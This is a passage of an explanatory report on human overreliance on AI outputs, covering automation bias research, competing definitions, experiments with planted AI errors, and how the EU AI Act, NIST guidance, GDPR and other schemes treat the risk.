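# Overreliance on AI systems: how organisations identify, assess and respond to the risk

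## What counts as overreliance on AI

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system more than its performance warrants. Typically, a person accepts a wrong or incomplete output, or lets the system make a decision that a person should have made. Psychologists and engineers studied the same behaviour in pilots and control-room operators long before language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot) existed, and much of the vocabulary used to describe it comes from their work.

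In 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which had to decide whether to let supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv into a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* quotes Chief Constable Craig Guildford telling MPs on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI." Later that month, according to The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, he wrote to a committee of MPs that the match had come from Copilot. Until a few days before the letter, he had believed that it came from a Google search.

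Guildford had also called the match one element in a document of eight or nine pages and stood by the main points, so the error does not prove that Copilot caused the ban. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a staff member and Guildford, by then a former chief constable, over the whole affair. The announcement was not a finding against any of them. The mistake is troubling for anyone who runs an organisation because it was so ordinary. One plausible detail sat among many others, and the man answering for the report did not know that an AI system had supplied it.

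### Four outcomes, and two settings

An AI system's output is either right or wrong, and the person who receives it either accepts it or does not.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects, ignores or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong or incomplete | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for people who build AI products, uses the same scheme, in which overreliance means accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs and good design helps people accept the correct ones and reject the rest. Underreliance is also a problem, because people reject help that would have been useful.

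Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool to summarise claim files, and a handler decides each claim. In a month the tool writes 1,000 summaries. Of these, 950 are right and 50 contain a mistake or omit a fact that would change the decision. The handlers accept 930 of the right summaries and needlessly reject 20. They catch 30 of the wrong ones and accept the other 20, and accepting those 20 is overreliance. The handlers reject 50 summaries in total, the same as the number that are wrong, so a manager who looked only at that total would think they had made no mistakes.

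The table does not cover delegation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance to include handing decisions to an AI system when that is inappropriate. If the invented insurer let the tool refuse claims by itself, no handler would accept or reject anything. The insurer would have overrelied on the tool when it set up the process.

Who can act on overreliance depends on the setting. When staff use AI at work, their employer (the deploying organisation, or "deployer" in EU law) chooses the tool and the task, and can require checks, train staff and review their work. When members of the public use an AI product, the developer ("provider" in EU law) can change the product, the instructions and the warnings, but cannot train or supervise users. A customer consulting an insurer's chatbot is an intermediate case, since both the insurer and the developer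 shape what the customer sees. The person harmed often differs too. A claims handler's mistake mainly harms the claimant, while someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may become ill themselves.

### From control rooms to language models

The basic worry is more than forty years old. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined process plants and flight decks where machines had taken over routine control. Designers automated what they could, which left people mostly to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, and the skills needed to take over fade without practice. More fundamentally, an operator has no good basis for judging the decisions of a computer that was installed because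 it decides better than the operator, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

Managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, someone could fill in a "reviewed by" box at the foot of an AI-written report without reading the report closely.

Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms in 1997. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, now called underreliance. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it can cause both misuse and disuse. A manager who gives each claims handler three minutes per summary has therefore helped cause the overreliance that follows.

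In the same decade the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, reproduces their formal definition, which describes people using automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

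In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which people missed events that an automated aid failed to report and also followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that alerted them when they needed to respond. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges showed that they were wrong, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

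The participants were undergraduates, not pilots, so the rates should not be applied to a cockpit or an office. Students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 without it, but the aid also made them miss things they would otherwise have seen. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same mix of benefit and harm in medicine. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the decision support failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without decision support.

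Errors of omission deserve more attention than they usually get, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In the invented claims team, a handler commits an error of commission if she pays for flood damage because the summary wrongly lists it as covered, and an error of omission if she pays because the summary leaves out an earlier claim for the same damage. Rereading the summary would not reveal the missing claim, so she would have to open the file to find it.

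Doctors were among those who applied these ideas to language models. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on infectious-disease consultations, predicted that models advising clinicians would lead to errors of commission. It cited precedents, including one in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

Language models complicate the problem because their output, unlike a gauge alarm, is not always simply right or wrong. A model's summary may have nine good sentences and a bad one, or it may answer a question that has no agreed answer. Before an organisation can fill in the four boxes of the table, it has to decide how bad a mistake must be for the whole output to count as wrong. The invented insurer counts an output as wrong if it contains a mistake that would change the decision on a claim, but a police force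 preparing evidence would want a stricter standard. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) also points out that people may take fluent and confident writing as a sign of credibility whether or not the content deserves it.

### Trust, bias, dependence and misuse

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, although people often use "overtrust" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and that researchers can infer little from high trust about whether someone accepts the right outputs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also distinguish the two, but describe overreliance as the behavioural consequence of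 excessive trust. Skitka's experiment does not fit that description well. The students underrated the aid, estimating that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. A staff survey that finds healthy scepticism about AI is therefore poor evidence that staff check its output.

Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. A claims handler without that bias may still accept a wrong AI summary because she has forty claims to clear by five o'clock. The right remedy depends on the cause, and training on cognitive bias would not give her more time to check the summaries.

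Dependence is a lasting pattern in which AI replaces a person's own judgement or practice. Ibrahim and colleagues call this overdependence and distinguish it from overreliance, which they treat as a failure in a particular instance. They stress that each can arise without the other. For example, a new handler who accepts one wrong summary on her first day has overrelied but is not dependent, while a colleague who has not read an original file for a year is dependent even if every summary was right. Either can lead to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or check the work. Members of the public can also become emotionally dependent, for instance by turning to a chatbot instead of other people for companionship.

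Overreliance differs from deliberate misuse in that it is typically unintentional. A fraudster who uses a language model to write fake claims knows what he is doing and gets what he wants. The older literature can mislead readers because Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean overreliance, without implying bad intent. Some cases are less clear. A handler who ticks "file checked" without opening the file means to skip the check but does not mean to let an error through. If the AI summary is wrong, she has both overrelied on it and made a false record.

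### The unchecked report that turned out right

Suppose now that a handler in the invented claims team receives an AI-written report on a claim, glances at the layout and sends it to the customer without opening the file. Every statement in the report is correct. Researchers disagree about how to define overreliance, so whether she overrelied on the AI depends on which definition an organisation adopts.

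Microsoft's framework and much of the experimental work define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this definition as it stands. Another ten use a narrower version, in which participants first record their own answer so that researchers can see whether the AI changed it. If someone was already wrong and then accepted a wrong output, the broader definition counts this as overreliance, but the narrower one does not, because the AI did not change the person's answer.

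Anyone with the right answers can measure overreliance by counting the AI errors people accept, but the result depends partly on luck. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI system gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this measure, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. It is plainly sensible for that person to accept the system's answer when unsure, yet doing so counts as overreliance on the rare occasion when the system is wrong.

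Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a further problem with the accepted-errors definition. The same person can seem to rely on a system both too little and too much. In an invented example, a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. A person accepts 84 of the right answers and replaces the other six with wrong ones. She then accepts nine of the ten wrong answers and corrects the last, so she makes 85 right decisions. Accepting every answer would have given her 90, so she seems to rely on the system too little. But nine of her 15 mistakes are accepted errors, so she also seems to rely on it too much.

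Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy, and consider it appropriate if she had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would, whatever the outcome. That expectation can rest on the system's past record or on the features of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera set the exposure except in snow, which they know it handles badly. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) applies a similar idea to checking, where people should put in more effort on tasks at which the tool is known to fail more often. References written by a general-purpose language model need checking one by one, because models so often invent them.

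By this standard, the handler may well have relied too much on the tool even though her report was correct. If the insurer had tested the tool on simple claims and found one error in 10,000, she did nothing wrong. But if all she knew was that about one summary in twenty is wrong, she took a chance with someone else's claim. The standard is incomplete, though, if it is read as comparing only the tool with an unaided person. The handler could also have used the report and spent four minutes comparing it with the file, and such a check may be needed even when the tool is more accurate than the handler.

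Guo and colleagues give this family of definitions a mathematical form. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then work out the level of reliance for a rational decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible choice between the two answers. Anyone above that level overrelies, and anyone below it underrelies. They measure the loss in payoff and divide it into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the part caused by following it on the wrong occasions. This removes the contradiction, but the formula describes a pattern over many decisions, so it cannot be used to decide whether a single report is a case of overreliance. It also does not fit the handler very well, because she never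 formed her own answer.

Karnatak and colleagues would also consider why the handler accepted the report. One handler may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, and another because the interface looks authoritative. A count of accepted outputs does not distinguish between them. The criticism is fair, but Karnatak and colleagues offer principles rather than a scoring method, so an employer would have to write its own rule for what counts as an adequate check.

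Even a single paper can use more than one definition. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance mainly as accepting errors and delegating inappropriately. But when they searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, they counted cases in which people relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". The difference may matter little in a database of failures, but it matters a great deal inside a company, where most unchecked outputs are right. Suppose the invented claims handlers opened the original file for 700 of their 1,000 summaries, catching 30 errors and missing five. The other 300 summaries included 15 wrong ones, all of which they accepted. Counting accepted errors gives 20 cases of overreliance. Counting unwarranted reliance could give as many as 300, but only 15 of the accepted errors would be among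 them, because the other five were missed by handlers who had checked the file.

A less common approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, judges whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse. Two of their 22 experiments use it. Under this view, the handler's correct report counts as "beneficial reliance" if she would have got the claim right alone, and as "beneficial over-reliance" if she would have got it wrong. The second label is odd, because over-reliance that improves a decision hardly needs correcting. To choose between the labels, the insurer would have to know what she would have decided without the tool.

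Judging overreliance by its effects makes more sense for the public. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage or a job, there may be no right answer to compare with, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that overreliance is harder to detect in such cases and possibly more consequential. How the person fares is then almost the only thing to examine, though it may take years to show and will have many other causes. At work the approach needs care because the person who benefits may not be the one who bears the risk, as with the handler who saves four minutes at the claimant's risk.

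Each definition also calls for different records.

| What counts as overreliance | Count for the invented team | What the organisation has to record | What it will not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors | 20 | The right answer for each output, or for a sample, and whether the handler accepted the output | Skipped checks on outputs that were right |
| Reliance without good reason | Up to 300 | Which outputs handlers checked and how, and the tool's error rate on each type of claim | Errors that survived a proper check |
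| Reliance that made things worse | Unknown without the handlers' own decisions | What handlers decide with and without the tool, and what happened to the claimant | Risky habits that have done no harm so far |

An organisation that can keep only one of these records will probably choose accepted errors, which are the easiest to defend in an argument. But that count can fall even when people rely on the tool as much as before. If the insurer buys a better tool and wrong summaries fall from 50 a month to five, accepted errors may drop from 20 to two without handlers opening any more files. The dashboard would show a tenfold improvement in overreliance, although only the tool had improved. A separate count of skipped checks would show that the handlers were working exactly as before.

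## Which laws, standards and risk lists name overreliance

Most of the laws and standards described here call for indirect measures, such as a trained reviewer, a written policy or a record of training. None limits how many wrong outputs staff may accept or how many checks they may skip. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing overreliance because it names automation bias, but the duty that mentions it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk and starts in December 2027. Until then, the Act's main relevant duty for employers is to help their staff understand AI, and lawmakers softened that duty in July 2026. The best-known American guidance is voluntary.

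### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definitions. A company counts as a provider even if someone else develops the system for it, as long as it markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. Someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as asking a chatbot about a rash at home, is not a deployer and has no duties. A company outside the EU can have duties if people in the EU use its system's output.

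Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

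The label "automation bias" merges the tendency to over-rely with the behaviour it leads to. The provider only has to make awareness of the tendency possible, so a clear warning and a screen showing the source documents might satisfy this part of Article 14 even if reviewers still accepted most wrong outputs. In Skitka's study, students knew that their automated aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

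A stronger argument for demanding more is that the article also requires oversight to address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, if the instructions for a recruitment tool require a recruiter to read each CV before rejecting the candidate, but the provider sells the tool as a way to process 500 CVs an hour, the provider can foresee that recruiters will skip that step. It would struggle to argue that it didn't need to design for this.

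Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Authority matters as much as training. If a reviewer needs a manager's permission to depart from a recommendation they can see is wrong, the employer has probably given the job to the wrong person. Support plausibly includes enough time, though the Act sets no minimum. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

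Neither article applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

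Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that system without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. The exemption applies to "operators", which include deployers. An employer could therefore buy an unchanged recruitment tool in 2028 and have no obligations under Article 26, if the provider first sold that tool in the EU in 2025. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Tools built on language models may lose the exemption sooner because providers often replace the underlying model, but the regulation's explanatory text does not make clear whether this counts as a significant design change.

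The high-risk class is also narrow. In insurance, Annex III covers only AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health cover. The invented claims team handles flood damage, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it, even though its handlers accept 20 wrong summaries a month.

Within the listed areas, a provider can still argue that its tool poses no significant risk because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the tool, and authorities can ask to see that documentation. Software that summarises benefit applications might qualify, unless it profiles the applicants. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the evidence on errors of omission, because leaving something out of the prepared material can determine the outcome of a case.

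### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 applies much more widely. It covers every provider and deployer, whatever their size or sector, and extends to contractors who use AI on their behalf. *AI literacy*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the article also applies to general-purpose chatbots. An insurer whose staff use a chatbot to summarise claims therefore already has a duty under Article 4.

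From 2 February 2025, organisations had to "ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people using AI for them, as the European Commission described the duty. Since 27 July 2026, they have instead had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union justified the change by arguing that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

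The employer now mainly has to show that it took suitable measures, whereas under the old wording an inspector could reasonably have asked whether the claims handlers understood the tool well enough. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type of measure, its content and duration, and who took part, but it does not require a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer.

An attendance list alone may not be enough. Measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the AI, and the people on whom they use it. If the invented insurer showed its claims handlers and its software developers the same half-hour video about chatbots, it would have a record of training but would struggle to show that it had considered the context. A session on how the summaries fail, with examples from real claims, would be easier to defend.

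The employer also has reason to check whether the training works, not just how many people attended. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends evaluating whether the measures met their objectives, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. For example, a claimant could lose money because a handler trusted a wrong summary.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require overseers to have the necessary competence, despite the softer wording of Article 4. A log of courses is weak evidence of competence, so an employer that expects to use a high-risk system after December 2027 would be unwise to rely only on evidence gathered for Article 4.

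### NIST's profile for generative AI

In the United States, the usual reference on overreliance is the 2024 generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Both come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance. The profile is voluntary. NIST's web page for the framework lists no later edition of the profile, although the agency is revising the 2023 framework itself.

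NIST lists twelve categories of generative AI risk and puts overreliance in one called "Human-AI Configuration". This category covers arrangements or interactions that can lead a person to treat the system as human or to experience "algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement". Algorithmic aversion is close to underreliance, so the category includes both relying too much on AI and relying too little. NIST adds that as systems become more reliable, people may come to over-rely on them or wrongly assume that AI content is better than content from other sources.

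When a person accepts an AI system's error, the incident can fall under two of NIST's twelve risk categories. NIST uses "Confabulation" for confident but false content, and gives the example of a false summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The false summary is confabulation, while the doctor's acceptance of it belongs to Human-AI Configuration. A footnote offers one possible grouping of the categories, which places confabulation among technical risks and Human-AI Configuration under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", together with help with chemical and biological weapons. This placement is odd for overreliance, since a doctor who trusts a false summary intends no harm.

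The profile also has long tables of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Anyone searching them for "over-reliance" will find only warnings about relying too much on quantitative metrics and on third-party data. Several actions nevertheless bear directly on the problem:

- record who is responsible for human oversight in the inventory of AI systems
- write acceptable-use policies for chatbots and for decision-making tasks, including which queries the system should refuse
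- consider individual and group cognitive biases when planning how to measure risk
- keep tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the AI's capabilities
- track the outcomes of people and AI working together
- test with real users whether the instructions are adequate.

For a claims manager, the most useful advice is to test the tool's accuracy separately from handlers' ability to catch its errors. A test that finds 95% of a tool's summaries are right doesn't measure whether handlers would notice the other 5%.

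NIST also suggests recording when people override the AI's decisions and examining whether the overrides relate to content provenance, meaning where content came from and how it has changed. It tags this action under "Information Integrity", so a manager who filtered the tables for "Human-AI Configuration" would miss it. The working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure, which helps explain why the actions on reliance are thin and scattered.

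A more recent NIST draft, from August 2026, is more direct. It advises that qualified staff should always review AI-generated content before an organisation uses it in decisions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. The draft concerns cybersecurity assessments and is open for comment until 15 October, so it is not a general rule. It also does not specify what an adequate review involves.

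### Risk lists and a management standard

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts risks collected from many earlier frameworks, has a heading for "Overreliance and unsafe use" within its domain on human-computer interaction. The heading also covers emotional dependence and inappropriate trust in emergencies, and a separate heading next to it covers loss of human agency and autonomy. The repository imposes no duties, but this coverage makes it a good checklist for a first risk workshop, particularly for a product aimed at the public.

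OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, included overreliance as the ninth entry in its 2023 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. In the 2025 edition, the ninth entry is misinformation, and overreliance appears inside it as a related problem. A security team that copies only the ten headings into its risk register will therefore omit the term. Delegation belongs under another entry, "excessive agency", which covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. If the invented insurer let its tool refuse claims by itself, that entry would be the closer match.

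ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can seek certification against it. Its controls have no heading for overreliance. The closest ones cover responsible use and keeping to a system's intended use. The standard also requires competent staff, a risk assessment and an assessment of effects on people. Certification is little evidence that an organisation manages overreliance unless the organisation has included it in its own risk assessment, so buyers should ask to see that assessment.

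### Personal data, medicine and insurance

Data protection law can apply where the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data protection authorities expect a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. If staff routinely apply the system's output without any real influence on the outcome, the authorities treat the decision as automated, even if it carries an employee's name.

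Overreliance can therefore change an organisation's legal position. If the invented insurer's tool began recommending refusals and handlers approved every one without opening the file, the insurer might believe that people were making the decisions while a regulator considered them automated. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score on which a lender drew strongly. The agency's legal obligations depended partly on how heavily the lender relied on the score.

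American medical law uses reliance differently, to help decide whether software is regulated as a medical device. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has fallen outside that regulation. Among other conditions, it must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it. This gives developers a good reason to show their evidence. But the test concerns the developer's intention, and doctors in a busy clinic may still rely primarily on the software.

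In August 2025 EIOPA, the European supervisory authority for insurance, published an opinion on insurers' use of AI systems outside the high-risk class. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems. EIOPA expects insurers to provide human oversight, keep records and train staff in proportion to the risk. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors, so it does not bind companies as a regulation does. It would still be the most relevant document for the invented claims team, since a supervisor could use it to judge the insurer's controls.

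| Scheme | Where overreliance fits | Status | Who must act | What to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy | Binding now | Providers and deployers | No set form; the Bundesnetzagentur advises recording content, duration and participants |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, as automation bias | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Oversight measures, in the technical file and the instructions |
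| AI Act, Article 26 | Human oversight | Binding from the same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | System logs; in practice, also who oversees and why they are competent |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Human-AI Configuration | Voluntary | Any organisation that adopts it | Oversight roles, use policies and measurement plans |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human-computer interaction | Reference list | Nobody | Nothing |
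| OWASP list, 2025 | Misinformation | Voluntary | Teams that build or secure applications | Nothing prescribed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No heading of its own; closest to responsible use | Voluntary, certifiable | Organisations seeking certification | Risk and impact assessments, staff competence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions | Binding now | Organisations that decide about people | Usually an impact assessment, with evidence of real human involvement |
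| US medical-device law | Conditions for exemption | Binding now | Software developers | Grounds for claiming the exemption |
| EIOPA opinion | Human oversight | Supervisory guidance | Supervisors and, through them, insurers | Records in proportion to the risk |

### How the heading decides the owner

Most companies keep a risk register in which every risk has a category and an owner. The category a company copies from one of these schemes can therefore determine who deals with overreliance, what they measure and which remedies they can use. In the hypothetical claims team, which had 50 wrong summaries, 20 accepted errors and 300 unopened files, each possible owner would notice a different part of the problem.

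If the insurer lists the risk under accuracy, it will probably go to the team that buys or builds the tool. That team will try to reduce the 50 errors, perhaps with a better model. This may help claimants more than anything else, but the team has no reason to count unopened files and no power to give handlers more time.

If an organisation classes overreliance as a security matter, the risk goes to the head of information security, whose staff look for attackers, leaks and excessive permissions. They can stop the tool from sending a refusal without approval. But a handler who trusts an ordinary mistake by the tool triggers no alarm, so the security staff may never learn of the 20 accepted errors.

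Filing it under conduct brings in compliance or human resources. The 300 unopened files then look like 300 breaches of procedure, and the obvious responses are reminders and discipline. Some handlers may deserve them. But if their manager allows three minutes per summary and a proper check takes four, punishing handlers will mostly lead them to hide the checks they skip.

If overreliance is classed as a human oversight risk, its natural owner is the head of claims operations, who can see that handlers caught 30 of the 50 errors and can change workloads, instructions and the rule about opening files. But the head of claims has a conflict of interest, because checking the other 300 files would take 20 hours a month, at four minutes each, and the same person has to meet a target for settling claims quickly.

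Operations is still best placed to own the risk in a team like this, because only operations controls the time and authority that reviewers need. The tool's buyers should report its error rate to the head of claims, and security should control what the tool can do without approval. Someone outside the claims department, such as the risk manager, should check the number of accepted errors, because the head of claims has a reason to want that number to be low.

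## Why people accept wrong AI output

People mostly accept wrong AI output because it looks the same as right output, and because checking it takes time and knowledge they may not have. When researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI advice, those who consulted it usually followed it, and even doctors trained to question AI made worse diagnoses. Researchers know much less about how much each cause contributes. A manager can take a list of possible causes from published work, but has to find out which matter in a particular team.

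Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes into features of the model, the product and the user, and discuss organisations more briefly. They link these causes to three judgements behind a person's decision to rely on AI: how likely the AI is to be right, how likely the person is to be right without it, and how much a mistake would matter. A claims handler rarely weighs these consciously, but a confidently worded summary can raise her opinion of the tool, and an unfamiliar type of claim can make her less sure of herself. If her manager never mentions errors, she may also conclude that they don't matter much.

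### What people do when the AI is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the test. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

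That figure includes some people who would have made the same mistake unaided, and who would not count as overreliant under the narrower definition. The chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one for each puzzle, and people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. The score of everyone with access to the chatbot is a better measure of the harm. They got 71.0% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Compared with having no chatbot, bad advice therefore lowered scores by about 14 percentage points, and good advice raised them by about 25.

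The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision is right.

The experiments used puzzles, and nobody lost money or health by getting one wrong. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that they were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". It is hard to say whether people at work would do better or worse. A professional knows the subject and may have to answer for a mistake, but checking an answer can take more effort at work. The participants had everything they needed on the screen, while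 a claims handler has to open a file and search it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that comes closer to professional work, with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

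Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Physicians with unaltered advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

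The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the 20-hour course helped, though the course did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. Similar problems predate the use of chatbots in medicine. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment from 2022 and 2023 in which Jabbour and co-authors showed written cases to clinicians in 13 US states. Systematically biased AI readings of medical images made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

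The best-known experiment with office workers also predates the physicians' trial. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested Boston Consulting Group consultants using GPT-4, then a leading language model. They released their results in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published them in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026).

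Business Data Solutions' notes, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), describe an experiment in which 758 consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write instructions for it. On creative product work that suited the model, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced much better work. Other consultants had to solve a business case by combining figures in a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews, a task the researchers had designed so that the model would fail. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

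Unlike the trial with physicians, this experiment compared professionals with and without AI, so it shows that access to the tool made some of their work worse. But the consultants knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would fail at it. A newer model might solve it. The researchers also counted wrong final answers, which are not quite the same as AI errors that people accepted.

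Later researchers dealt with the problem of ageing models by planting errors. Shaw and Nave decided when their chatbot, which used GPT-4o, would be wrong, so their results do not depend on which questions GPT-4o would otherwise have got wrong. Their work and the physicians' trial also added to the older finding by showing that access to AI makes people more confident even when the AI is often wrong, and that professionals who have learned about its failings still follow bad advice. None of these experiments measured how often people accept errors in their ordinary jobs, where the tool is usually right and its errors are not planted.

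### The model and the product

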